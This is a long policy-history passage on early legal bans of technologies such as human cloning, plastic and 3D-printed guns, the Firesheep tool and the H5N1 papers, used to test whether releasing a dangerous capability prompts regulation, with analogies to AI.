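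Baroness Knight complained that two eminent lawyers in the House of Lords had warned ministers that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and that a law professor on the HFEA had given the same advice (Hansard, 2001). The government had promised in August 2000 to put the ban in its own statute, but Baroness Walmsley pointed out that the bill was missing from the Queen's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. A government spokesman nonetheless told the Lords that "everyone involved in this issue thought that human cloning was banned" (Hansard, *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*).

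The ProLife Alliance, a group that campaigned against abortion and embryo research, challenged the government's reading of the Act in court. On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane accepted that the government had a "powerful case" but read the Act literally and ruled for the group. The immediate effect was that anyone in Britain could create a cloned human embryo, for research or for birth, without a licence, which was the opposite of what the group wanted.

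Parliament banned reproductive cloning only 19 days after the ruling. According to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 Explanatory Notes* (2001), the government introduced the bill on 21 November, the Lords passed it on 26 November and the Commons on 29 November, and it became law on 4 December. The Act made it a crime to place in a woman any human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a maximum sentence of ten years.

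Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill* records two reasons for the hurry from Hazel Blears, the minister who took the bill through the Commons. People from overseas had said they intended to come to Britain to clone human beings, and recent developments in the United States showed that the technology had advanced. The second reason can't explain why the government introduced the bill, because the American news came four days later, on 25 November, when the company Advanced Cell Technology announced that it had cloned human embryos that grew to a few cells. The court ruling and the declared plans of would-be cloners had been enough to prompt the bill. Baroness Knight mocked the idea that one Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, could keep the whole of Parliament working at full speed when the Home Secretary might simply have refused him entry.

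This episode fits poorly with the availability argument. Parliament passed a criminal statute in under three weeks against something nobody could do, partly because of what a few people said they would do. It helped that ministers had already promised the measure and that almost everyone in Parliament supported its aim. Even the bill's opponents mostly complained that it was rushed or too narrow.

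The legal gap was short-lived. The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling on 18 January 2002 (Hansard, 2002). The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed on 13 March 2003 in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). The judges held that the words "where fertilisation is complete" settled when the Act begins to protect an embryo, and were not meant to exclude embryos made in some other way, because nobody in 1990 had thought of one.

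That brought cloned embryos under the HFEA, but it did not revive the specific prohibition. According to ICLR's summary of *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the court considered separately whether the clause on replacing an embryo's nucleus ruled out a licence, and decided that the HFEA could license nuclear replacement. The only words Parliament had aimed at cloning in 1990 therefore did not prohibit the method that worked. That method was instead covered by the general rule against creating an embryo without permission, which judges interpreted broadly.

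Judges cannot be sure of rescuing a statute in this way. Emily Jackson, a law lecturer at the London School of Economics and a member of the HFEA, wrote in Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* that courts may not fill gaps by asking what Parliament would have wanted had it foreseen a new technique, because that would be making law. The judges could rescue the statute here only because they found that Parliament had not meant to distinguish between ways of creating an embryo. Jackson expected further challenges to the 1990 wording and thought its language might eventually strain "beyond breaking point".

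The worst effect of the old wording was probably false confidence. Ministers who believe that a law already covers a danger have little reason to write a better one, and Britain had no dedicated cloning statute for more than four years after Dolly. But a ban that people believe in may deter them even if it is legally weak. In an earlier English case, investors neglected mechanised sawmills for a long time because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them. As far as anyone knows, nobody tried to clone a person in Britain while the law was in doubt.

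### Describing something that does not exist yet

Lawmakers who ban a technology before it exists have to guess how it will work. The cloning laws dealt with this problem in different ways, and most had some trouble.

| Law | What it prohibited | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 1984 | "Cloning", without a definition | Might have covered the copying of cells and genes |
| United Kingdom, 1990 | Replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell | Missed the method used for Dolly, which starts with an egg |
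| Germany, 1990 | Producing an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo or a person | Left room for argument over "embryo" and "same" |
| Council of Europe, 1998 | Creating a human being genetically identical to another | Bound only the countries that ratified it |
| United Kingdom, 2001 | Placing in a woman an embryo not created by fertilisation | Left out animals, artificial wombs and export |

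Germany's 1990 Act described the result of cloning and left the method open, which worked better than Britain's approach. DRZE's *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany* reads the wording as prohibiting nuclear replacement, even for research, although this had not been done with an adult mammal's cell when the Act was written. The wording still left room for two objections. The Act says elsewhere that "embryo" already means a fertilised egg, and a cloned egg is never fertilised. A defendant might also have argued that a clone does not have the "same" genetic information as the original, because a small part of a cell's genetic material lies outside the nucleus. *Embryonic Stem Cell Research According to German and European Law* mentions a report on whether new developments required lawmakers to amend the Act. The Council of Europe's protocol, written after Dolly, when its drafters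 knew how the technique worked, dealt with the second objection by defining "genetically identical" as having the same set of nuclear genes.

In 2001 British ministers avoided the words "cloning" and "cell nuclear replacement". They argued that scientists used such terms inconsistently, and they wanted the ban to cover methods that might still seem impossible. Their bill instead made it a crime to place in a woman any embryo not created by fertilisation, so they did not have to predict future techniques. Members of both Houses pointed out that the bill did not mention implanting a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, or sending one abroad. Blears accepted that the government would have to return to these matters if it lost its appeal.

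A ban on everything outside a short list of permitted methods can also block treatments that nobody has invented yet. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* allowed doctors to place only a "permitted" embryo in a woman, but it let the government later extend that category by regulation to cover treatments for inherited mitochondrial disease. It also deleted the 1990 clause on replacing an embryo's nucleus. That clause had not covered the technique used to clone Dolly, and it was arguably an obstacle to one of the mitochondrial treatments, in which doctors move nuclear material from one embryo to another.

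Lawmakers can also plan to correct their mistakes. Two Australian federal Acts of 2002 banned reproductive and research cloning but required an independent review after two years. According to the Parliament of Victoria's *Therapeutic Cloning* (2007), that review led the federal parliament to permit research cloning under licence in 2006, and Victoria's government introduced a matching bill in March 2007. Both measures kept the ban on reproductive cloning. Victoria had passed its original ban in 1984, but scientists did not grow human embryonic stem cells until 1998, so the members who voted for the ban could hardly have weighed the medical research it might prevent. A compulsory review is one answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because it lets a legislature act early and obliges it to reconsider the law once it knows more.

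This history doesn't show that waiting would have produced better laws. If Parliament had waited for a cloned child before writing the 1990 Act, it would have known which technique to describe, but too late to prevent that birth. Acting early in Britain led to a lawsuit, a hurried statute and 19 days in which reproductive cloning was legal on one judge's reading. Such problems are worth accepting when the harm is serious and the error is easy to repair. An early law could do much more damage if it suppressed something useful and had no review clause.

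### Whether low demand explains the bans

A common explanation for the cloning bans is that governments can easily prohibit what few people want. Reproductive cloning offered little that IVF did not already provide, and no large industry, army or group of patients depended on it. Animal evidence suggested it was dangerous for mother and child. It also disgusted people across the political spectrum. In the 2001 Commons debate, one member doubted that any colleague present would declare support for human cloning.

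Research cloning is a useful test of this explanation because the laboratory work is the same as in reproductive cloning until implantation, and only the demand differs. Scientists wanted cloned embryos for stem cells, and patients with Parkinson's disease or diabetes hoped for treatments. Research cloning was mostly harder to ban, as we would expect if demand matters. Britain licensed it, Australia banned it but reversed the ban within four years, and in the United States the dispute over it blocked a federal law against either kind of cloning. Germany kept its prohibition despite the same scientific interest. Demand makes a ban less likely, but strong moral conviction can outweigh it.

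This limits what cloning can prove about artificial intelligence. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, companies earn large sums from them, and governments want them for defence. A dangerous capability that lawmakers try to restrict will often come from the same model that people use for ordinary work, much as one cloned embryo could be used for either research or reproduction. The cloning laws suggest that a legislature can act early against a use that almost nobody defends, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it will restrict a profitable technology based on an announcement.

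Historians who study technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built offer evidence that demand for a technology does not guarantee its development. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them, although few weapons bring more power or prestige. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Such cases are easy to overlook because weapons that were never built get little attention. People may have wanted an abandoned technology, even if it looks useless in hindsight, and held back because of the risk, a treaty or public pressure.

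But these cases don't closely fit the availability argument. In most of them, a government stopped its own project, which requires a decision by a few officials rather than a legislative majority. Some projects also ended because they cost too much or because rival departments quarrelled, so they are poor evidence that governments restrain technologies because they are dangerous. They do show that people don't always build something valuable just because they can.

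In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the writer Kevin Kelly counted about 40 large-scale bans on particular technologies in the past thousand years, imposed by nations, cultures or religious groups. He found that bans had become shorter as technology changed faster, and argued that a ban can postpone a technology but never eliminate it. His chart of how long bans last includes only those that have ended, which makes bans look shorter than they are. Germany's law on cloning, which has lasted more than 35 years, would not appear. Kelly may still be right in the very long run. Chinese scientists announced the birth of cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical barrier to cloning a person is probably lower than when most of these laws passed. But postponing a dangerous technology by several decades would be a considerable success.

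### Blinding lasers

The other familiar example of an early ban is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which a United Nations conference added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in October 1995. It prohibits states from using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It came into force in July 1998, before any army had used such weapons widely in war.

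Blinding lasers were much closer to being available than human cloning. Several countries had worked on them, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale by 1995. Negotiators therefore knew what they were prohibiting and avoided the British drafters' problem. As with the 1988 US law on undetectable guns, the ban came after engineers could conceive of the technology but before it was widely used. Campaigners led by the International Committee of the Red Cross could also describe the injury vividly, since people can easily imagine going blind.

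Armed forces gave up little by accepting the protocol. Armies relied on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not ban those uses, even when they blind someone by accident. It also does not expressly forbid states to develop or manufacture the weapons it bans them from using. Negotiators had separated the use that most governments were willing to give up from the ones they wanted to keep, which the US Congress could not agree to do for cloning.

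## 3D-printed guns: what lawmakers did before and after the files were released

The American law on undetectable guns is another early ban. Officials had worried about such weapons since the 1980s, and in May 2013 a group in Texas published computer files from which anyone with a 3D printer could make a plastic pistol. One can therefore compare what officials did before and after the release, which is not possible with cloning because nobody has cloned a person.

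### A ban on guns that nobody had made

In the 1980s the Austrian company Glock began selling a pistol with a plastic frame. According to The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, newspapers called it the "Hijacker Special" after reports that the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi wanted to order hundreds. The nickname was misleading because the pistol contained plenty of metal.

A House subcommittee held a hearing on two bills against undetectable guns in May 1986. According to the House Subcommittee on Crime's *Firearms That Can Escape Detection* (1986), the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, said existing equipment could detect every gun then in production. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, said manufacturers could already make an all-plastic gun that the equipment would miss. But the ATF's witness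 said the bureau had no evidence that such a gun existed or was feasible with the technology immediately available to it, according to testimony quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Firearms associations opposed the bills, arguing that the government should improve its detectors and that a ban would hold back gun design.

The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that nobody had yet manufactured a plastic gun, although a Florida company held a patent on one and planned to start production in about two years. William Hughes, the subcommittee's chairman, said the legislation was meant to prevent the problem before such guns became widely available, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs Five-Year Ban on Plastic Firearms*. The Undetectable Firearms Act became law in November 1988. It prohibits making, selling or possessing a gun that a standard metal detector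 would miss, or whose main parts do not show their true shape on an airport X-ray machine.

The Act is a clear case of a pre-emptive law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Undetectable Firearms Act* (2024) notes that the Act did not ban any mass-produced gun when it passed. Even the Glock stayed legal, though a defender of the availability argument could reply that the alarm had started with this gun, which people could already buy. Like the cloning bans, the Act placed almost no burden on existing owners and manufacturers, which helps explain its overwhelming support from both parties.

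The Act's effect is harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found no federal criminal case between 2000 and 2016 in which the ban was among the five leading charges. However, courts convicted 146 people under the related penalty between 2000 and 2022. A former ATF firearms expert told The Trace that enforcement was largely symbolic because modern security equipment can detect non-metallic threats. John Donohue, a law professor at Stanford, thought the Act still deterred companies from designing guns to evade detectors. A low number of prosecutions would be consistent with both views.

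Congress also gave the Act an expiry date. It has renewed the Act four times, in 1998, 2003, 2013 and 2024, most recently until 2031. In the Congressional Record's *Extension of Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 for 10 Years* (2013), Representative Bobby Scott explained that Congress had authorised the ban for limited periods because it expected the technology to change. Like the compulsory review in Australia's cloning laws, the expiry dates obliged legislators to return to the subject, and one of them fell seven months after the first printed pistol.

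### The announcement of 2012

Defense Distributed, a nonprofit led by a law student named Cody Wilson, announced in 2012 that it would design a gun that anyone could print. Federal law requires a licence to make guns for sale, but generally not for personal use. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argued that printers made this exception much more important, since anyone with a printer and the right files could now make an untraceable weapon.

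By that December the group had fired six shots from a rifle assembled partly from printed parts. Steve Israel, a Democratic congressman from New York, held a press conference at a Long Island airport on 7 December 2012. He called on Congress to renew the 1988 Act and said it was "just a matter of time" before printers could make an entire gun, according to Newsday's *Rep. Steve Israel urges Congress to renew Wiki Weapon ban* (2012). TheBlaze's *Congressman to Call for Renewed Ban on Guns...the Plastic Ones* (2012) quotes him as wanting to stop the weapons "before they are as easy to come by as a Google search". Israel introduced a bill on 10 April 2013, according to a letter to colleagues published by Weinberg (2013), who worked on printing policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

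Israel therefore had a draft law ready four weeks before the files for a complete gun were released, and a deadline in December would force a vote. He was responding to more than an announcement, because Defense Distributed had already shown a partly printed rifle in use and had begun posting files in 2012. Congress did not pass his bill, but the episode contradicts the idea that politicians ignore a technology until people can use it.

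Israel's first draft also shows a weakness of acting early. It focused on 3D printing, although how someone made an undetectable gun makes little difference to airport security. Weinberg later wrote that many lawmakers seemed surprised that people could make guns at home at all, which Americans had done for decades. Public Knowledge asked Israel to focus on undetectable guns instead of printers, and he did so in a revised bill. He learned this from specialists, who could have explained it just as well if nobody had released the files.

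The printer manufacturer MakerBot acted before any legislature did. After a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, the company removed gun files from its design-sharing website, citing its terms of use. The gunman had not used a printed gun. Defense Distributed responded by opening an online library for the removed files, and AIwire (2013) reports that it later used this library to publish the complete pistol.

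### What followed the release

Defense Distributed showed the pistol working on 3 May 2013 and published the files two days later. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. On 8 May the State Department wrote to ask the group to take down the files, along with nine others, while officials decided whether publishing them broke the rules on arms exports. Those rules require a licence to send technical data about weapons abroad, and anyone abroad can download a file from a public website.

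Wilson complied but doubted that complying would make much difference. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*, he told Forbes that removing all the data from public access "might be an impossible standard". The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, refused to remove its copies. The American Bar Association's *ABA Journal* noted that people had already posted the plans in other countries.

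The State Department's letter is the best evidence in this history that release gets a quick reaction. But its legal effect was narrow, since officials used an existing power and only against online publication. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard the case, observed that Americans could legally make the weapons at home and still could however it ruled. The department also took far longer to settle the question it had raised. Defense Distributed waited nearly two years for an answer to its request for a ruling, and officials acted only after it sued, according to EFF, a digital rights group that supported it in court.

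Congress did much less. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* reports that Israel renewed his call for a law as soon as the working pistol appeared, and that Senator Charles Schumer announced he would join him. In mid-November, ATF officials told The Washington Times (2013) that they had received a request to brief members of Congress on homemade guns, and a spokesperson said any decision on the law was up to Congress. Attorney General Eric Holder publicly supported renewal that month. The trade publication 3D Printing Industry linked his statement to a recent shooting at Los Angeles International Airport, where the gunman used a conventional rifle.

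The House passed an extension on 3 December 2013. The Senate passed it on 9 December, the day the law was due to expire, and President Obama signed it that night. The amendment only changed the number 25 to 35, which gave the Act ten more years, and did not mention printing. Members of both parties had heard in the debate that a plastic gun could satisfy the law with metal that its owner could easily remove, but the amendment left that gap open. Israel wanted to require metal in a part that the gun needed in order to fire, but he voted for the extension because "even a loophole in a law is better than no law at all". According to LegiScan's *Undetectable Firearms Modernization Act of 2013* (2013), his new bill reached a subcommittee in January 2014, its last recorded action.

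This vote is a hard test for the claim that release brings legislation. The capability was available worldwide, news coverage had been enormous, a bill was ready and Congress had to vote on something. Congress renewed the existing law, as it had in 1998 and 2003, when nobody could print a gun. The release may have made renewal more urgent, but only the law's expiry date changed.

Philadelphia went further in November 2013, when its city council voted unanimously to ban anyone without a manufacturer's licence from printing a gun or any part of one, with fines of up to $2,000. According to Philadelphia Magazine's *Philly Becomes First City to Ban 3-D Gun Printing*, the sponsor's director of legislation said that the ban was "all pre-emptive" and that the sponsor did not know of anyone printing guns in the city. The ban came before any local crime but after the pistol's files were released,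 so anyone in Philadelphia with a suitable printer could already have made one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill to ban 3-D printing of guns advances* traced the council's concern to the video that Defense Distributed had posted in May.

### The settlement of 2018

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015, arguing that the export rules violated its freedom of speech. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to suspend the rules while the case continued. But in the summer of 2018, the Trump administration settled, agreeing to let the group publish its files worldwide and to pay some of its legal costs.

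On 30 July 2018, eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the settlement. A federal judge in Seattle blocked it the next day, after the group had already begun to repost the files. In November, New Jersey made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed manufacturer. That was about four months after the settlement became public and five and a half years after the original release.

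The files had been circulating on other websites throughout those years, so the settlement barely changed access to them. But it made national news and suggested that the federal government had stopped trying to control them. New Jersey's timing fits Kingdon's and Baumgartner's emphasis on attention better than it fits the availability argument, because legislators responded to a sudden change in the government's position on files that people had been able to download since 2013.

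The fight over the settlement ended with the federal government moving control of most 3D-printed gun files from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 2020, a transfer that a court of appeals let go ahead in 2021. The Commerce Department's rules still required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. The states therefore won part of what they wanted, although no court could delete the copies people already had.

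### Gun kits and the Supreme Court

Printing is only one way to make a "ghost gun", a gun without a serial number that police can trace. For years many people found it easier to buy a kit of nearly finished parts and complete the gun at home. Police sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Trace reported in 2019 that 30 percent of the guns federal agents recovered in California had no serial number.

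The ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that treated many kits as firearms under the Gun Control Act of 1968, so sellers had to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. Manufacturers and gun owners argued that the agency had gone beyond the statute. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, holding that the 1968 Act covered at least some kits.

The executive branch issued the rule under an old statute, without a new law from Congress, and a court upheld it. The rule also depended on companies that sold kits, because the government could require them to keep records and run background checks. A person who downloads a free file and prints a gun at home does not deal with such a seller. Wilson's files had been public for nine years by 2022, but federal regulators acted first against the commercial product that police were finding in large numbers.

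### The 2024 killing and the state laws of 2026

On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan. Police said the man they arrested five days later was carrying a partly printed pistol. He pleaded not guilty. The case gave printed guns more publicity than any event since 2013. In 2025 Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, asked a 3D-printer manufacturer to block gun files, and in January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed making such blocking compulsory.

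In 2023, before the killing, a member of New York's legislature had proposed background checks for people buying 3D printers, so the idea cannot have originated with the killing. The killing probably helped an existing campaign. Congress passed no law on printed guns in response, but three states did in 2026.

Washington's governor signed House Bill 2320 on 24 March. The law, which took effect on 1 July, made it illegal to use 3D printers or computer-controlled milling machines to make guns without the proper permits, according to The Western Front (2026). A separate bill to control the printers themselves stalled (Fabbaloo, *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*, 2026). In the text of the law, legislators described printed and milled guns as a growing threat that let people evade background checks (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill 2320*, 2026).

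New York followed on 27 May. Its legislature put the measure into a budget bill that passed the Senate 39 to 22 and the Assembly 93 to 47, according to *New York* (2026) by NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm. The law created new crimes for printing guns and made New York the first state to require manufacturers to equip printers with technology that blocks gun files. Everytown for Gun Safety welcomed it in *New York Shuts Down the Plastic Pipeline* (2026) as a way to stop illegal guns at the point of manufacture. But the blocking requirement is not yet binding, because a working group must first study whether the technology can work.

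California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). An earlier version would have required manufacturers to certify each model of printer, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reports that the Assembly's version also made it a misdemeanour for owners to disable the blocking system. Legislators removed the compulsory certification before the final vote and postponed the central requirement.

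Under the final law, the restriction on sales cannot take effect until ASTM International, a private body that writes industry standards, publishes one for blocking technology. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), California's Department of Justice must start checking for a standard by July 2027. If it finds one and decides that the technology is feasible, it has two years to issue requirements, and the restriction begins a year later. Even if a standard were ready at the first check, the restriction might not apply until 2030. If there is still no standard by July 2029, the department can stop looking, and the restriction may never take effect.

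By early October 2026, all three bills were law. Washington's restrictions on making guns with printers were in force, and the new crimes in New York's law did not depend on any further study. But no manufacturer yet had to build blocking technology into a printer, because New York and California had not yet determined whether it was feasible. Legislators in those two states acted before harm became common, but they delayed the blocking requirement until someone could show that the technology worked.

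Opponents doubt that anyone will develop the blocking technology. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026) cites printing professionals who say that it does not exist and cannot be built. EFF, from a different political position, makes a similar objection to New York's law and adds that people who want to print guns illegally can build their own printers from common equipment. It also warns that the law could make people liable for reselling old printers. Tuccille's *Politicians Consider Soviet-Style Controls on 3D Printers* (2026) reports that Weinberg, by then at New York University, said screening software would miss many real gun parts and flag some parts unrelated to guns.

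Restrictions on printers also burden people who never print a gun. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) argues that software that inspects every design threatens users' privacy and speech. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* says some brands might leave New York and printers built from open-source designs might become unusable there. Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way*, from a group that campaigned for California's bill, replies that the final version applies only to future sales and gives manufacturers time to adapt. The delay answers some of the complaints about haste, but not the one about evasion, since a person can alter a printer after buying it.

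### Three readings of the record

The dates allow a rough comparison of how long officials took to react to each event.

| Event | Official reaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First House hearing on plastic guns, May 1986 | Undetectable Firearms Act, November 1988 | 30 months |
| Israel's public warning, December 2012 | His bill, April 2013, which never passed | 4 months |
| Release of the pistol files, May 2013 | State Department letter | 3 days |
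| Release of the pistol files, May 2013 | Philadelphia council's vote, November 2013 | 6 months |
| Release of the pistol files, May 2013 | Renewal of the 1988 Act, with only the date changed | 7 months |
| Federal settlement, summer 2018 | New Jersey's ban on sharing files, November 2018 | About 4 months |
| Killing in Manhattan, December 2024 | New York's law on printers, May 2026 | Nearly 18 months |

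The release of the files plausibly forced the State Department and Philadelphia to act, since both did so soon afterwards and mainly because of the files. It did not force Congress, which had banned undetectable guns 25 years before the release and declined to strengthen the ban afterwards. Release is also a weak explanation for the state laws, because the internet made the files available everywhere on the same day. New Jersey, New York, Washington and California passed laws against printed guns under Democratic governors and legislatures, while Texas, where Defense Distributed is based, did not. The politics of gun control can explain that difference. At most, release gave legislators who already favoured gun control another reason to act.

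On a second reading, releasing the files made the law ineffective. Nobody could recall them after the first two days, just as nobody can recall an AI model's open weights. The government's order restrained one publisher, but others went on to produce more capable designs, and California was still suing distributors of gun files in February 2026. The inability to recall the files also helps explain why legislators turned to printers, which are harder to copy than files, even though schools and hobbyists use them every day.

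Laws on 3D-printed guns can still be enforced after the files are released. The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 applies to a person who carries an undetectable gun whether or not the plans are online, and New Jersey can prosecute someone who hands out files that are also available abroad. Such laws may deter people who have something to lose, and they let prosecutors bring charges before anyone fires a shot. Release did make it impossible to prevent access altogether, but that would have been difficult anyway once cheap printers were on sale.

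The remaining explanation is that crimes moved legislators more than the release of files did. The Newtown shooting led MakerBot to remove files that had been on its site for some time, and police were recovering more ghost guns before the federal rule on kits was issued. But crimes did not always lead to laws. In the December 2013 debate, Scott complained that nearly a year after Newtown, the House had taken no steps against gun violence and its Judiciary Committee had held no hearings on it. A partly printed pistol was unlikely to produce a federal statute when the murder of 20 children had not. Researchers have measured how many gun bills follow mass shootings across many states, which tests this explanation better than a single history can.

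Police statistics may matter more than individual crimes, at least to regulators. The ATF could point to a twelvefold rise in traced ghost guns over four years, and it already had a statute it could apply. A single killing provides neither a trend to cite nor the legal authority to act. This would explain why kits, which were common at crime scenes, came under federal control before home printing did.

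Defense Distributed published its files to show that gun control was futile. On its website, the group asked how governments would behave if every citizen had "near instant access to a firearm through the internet", as quoted by The New American, and it sued officials when they objected. A developer who releases a dangerous AI system to prompt regulation would have the opposite aim, and could brief officials, support a bill and keep the power to withdraw the system. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a cooperative release can help lawmakers. It is better evidence of what a developer loses by releasing something in a form that cannot be withdrawn, because the files stayed on the internet even after Wilson complied three days later.

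## Dangers demonstrated in order to prompt a response

Defense Distributed published its gun files to defeat regulation. Other people have revealed dangers partly to prompt action, and their cases test the strategic claim more directly. These people range from a software developer who gave away a working hacking tool to scientists who warned about an organism that nobody had made.

### A hacking tool that anyone could use

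In 2010 most popular websites encrypted a user's password but left much of the later traffic unencrypted. Someone on the same open wireless network, such as a café's, could therefore take over the user's account. Eric Butler, a software developer, wanted companies to encrypt everything. At a security conference in San Diego on 24 October, he released Firesheep in full, as a free browser extension that let people with little technical skill hijack accounts on Facebook, Twitter and other sites. In *Firesheep*, Butler (2010) wrote that websites had ignored their responsibility to users for too long and that everyone should "demand a more secure web".

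People downloaded the tool more than 129,000 times in just over a day. In *Firesheep, a day later*, Butler proposed to judge its success by how many sites adopted proper security, not by the attention it got. The Harvard Crimson's *A Woolly Decision* (2010) approved of his aim but said the way he released the tool was damaging because it let inexperienced hackers break into other people's accounts.

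Facebook offered full encryption as an option in January 2011, three months after the release, and Twitter (2011) did the same on 15 March. Twitter did not make encryption the default until early 2012, according to iTnews' *Twitter now HTTPS by default*. Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) announced the same change for all users in July 2013 and reported that only about 35 percent had turned encryption on before the company began moving users over.

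These companies faced other pressures besides Firesheep. Google had already made encryption the default for Gmail in January 2010, after outsiders intercepted login details, according to eWeek's *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users*. A press account quoted by Willison (2011) describes how Facebook responded when someone was stealing passwords across Tunisia during the uprising of January 2011. The writer Jillian York mentioned both Tunisia and Firesheep when she welcomed Facebook's new option. Firesheep probably hastened the change, but we can't tell from the dates by how much.

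Legislators did very little. In February 2011 Senator Charles Schumer, who later joined the campaign against printed guns, released a letter asking Amazon, Facebook, Twitter, Yahoo and eight other companies to encrypt their sites by default (Newsday). He named Firesheep as a reason, according to eWeek's *Schumer Calls on Amazon, Twitter to Switch to More Secure HTTPS*. The letter had no legal force, and Facebook had introduced encryption as an option a month earlier.

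The companies had known about the weakness for years. Other programmers had released similar tools in 2007, 2008 and 2009, and Butler and his colleague Ian Gallagher wrote that very little changed after each one. Those tools were just as available as Firesheep, but mostly technical people used them. Firesheep, like ChatGPT, was easier to use, which brought it a very large audience and made the problem embarrassing. Even so, in their December talk, *Firesheep*, Butler and Gallagher (2010) reported 919,997 downloads and still described the problem as huge.

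Firesheep is a poor guide to more dangerous technologies because it was unusually easy to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a website can repair a flaw for all its users by changing its own code. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so publishing research on how to make them may help attackers much more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that raising the alarm is redundant if defenders already know about a problem. Butler's experience suggests an exception, because companies that knew about the problem had little reason to fix it until their users knew too.

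### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams submitted papers describing versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus University in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US government had funded the research. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but a form that passed easily between them could cause a pandemic.

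Neither team was trying to provoke regulation. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Kawaoka argued that people who monitor wild viruses could look for the mutations his team had identified. He wanted public health agencies to act, but policymakers focused mostly on controlling research like his.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, asked for the papers to appear without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The US National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced the request on 20 December. The request was not binding, and the authors disagreed with it. Officials also began work on a system of gated access, which would have given the full details to people with a legitimate need for them.

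In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days (Luiggi, *H5N1 Researcher Speaks Out*). They later extended the halt to about a year. On 29 March the US government introduced a policy on "dual-use" research, which people could also use to cause harm. According to CIDRAP's *US debuts life sciences dual-use research policy* (2012), the policy required federal agencies to review the studies they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the agencies could not reduce the risks, they had to consider asking authors to remove details, classifying the research or withdrawing funding.

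The policy came 100 days after the public request to withhold the methods, and before either paper appeared in full. The NSABB changed its mind about publication on 30 March, after seeing revised manuscripts and new evidence. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

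This is good evidence that officials can respond to an announcement while the dangerous details remain unpublished. But they could act quickly because the government funded the work and needed no new law to set conditions on its own grants. It lacks this power over a private AI developer that does not depend on federal money. Officials were already preparing an oversight policy in December, so the papers may have sped it up without being its only cause.

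In October 2014 the government went further and paused funding for research expected to make influenza and two other kinds of virus more contagious or more deadly, a type of "gain-of-function" research. By then a series of accidents at government laboratories, unrelated to the H5N1 papers, had added to the concern. The pause affected 18 projects, although seven received exemptions. Officials replaced the pause with a risk review in 2017, and the government was still funding such experiments in late 2021, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021). GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the health department did not always share key information about these reviews with the public, so outsiders have trouble judging how strict they were.

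### Horsepox

David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, came closer to demonstrating a danger on purpose. In July 2017 the journal *Science* reported that his team had used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a virus scientists believed was extinct. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. The result implied that someone could bring smallpox back. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, and *PLOS ONE* published the full paper in January 2018.

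Evans worked with an American drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. He also argued that the world had to accept that a virus of this kind could be recreated before it could decide what to do. Experts had disagreed about whether this was possible.

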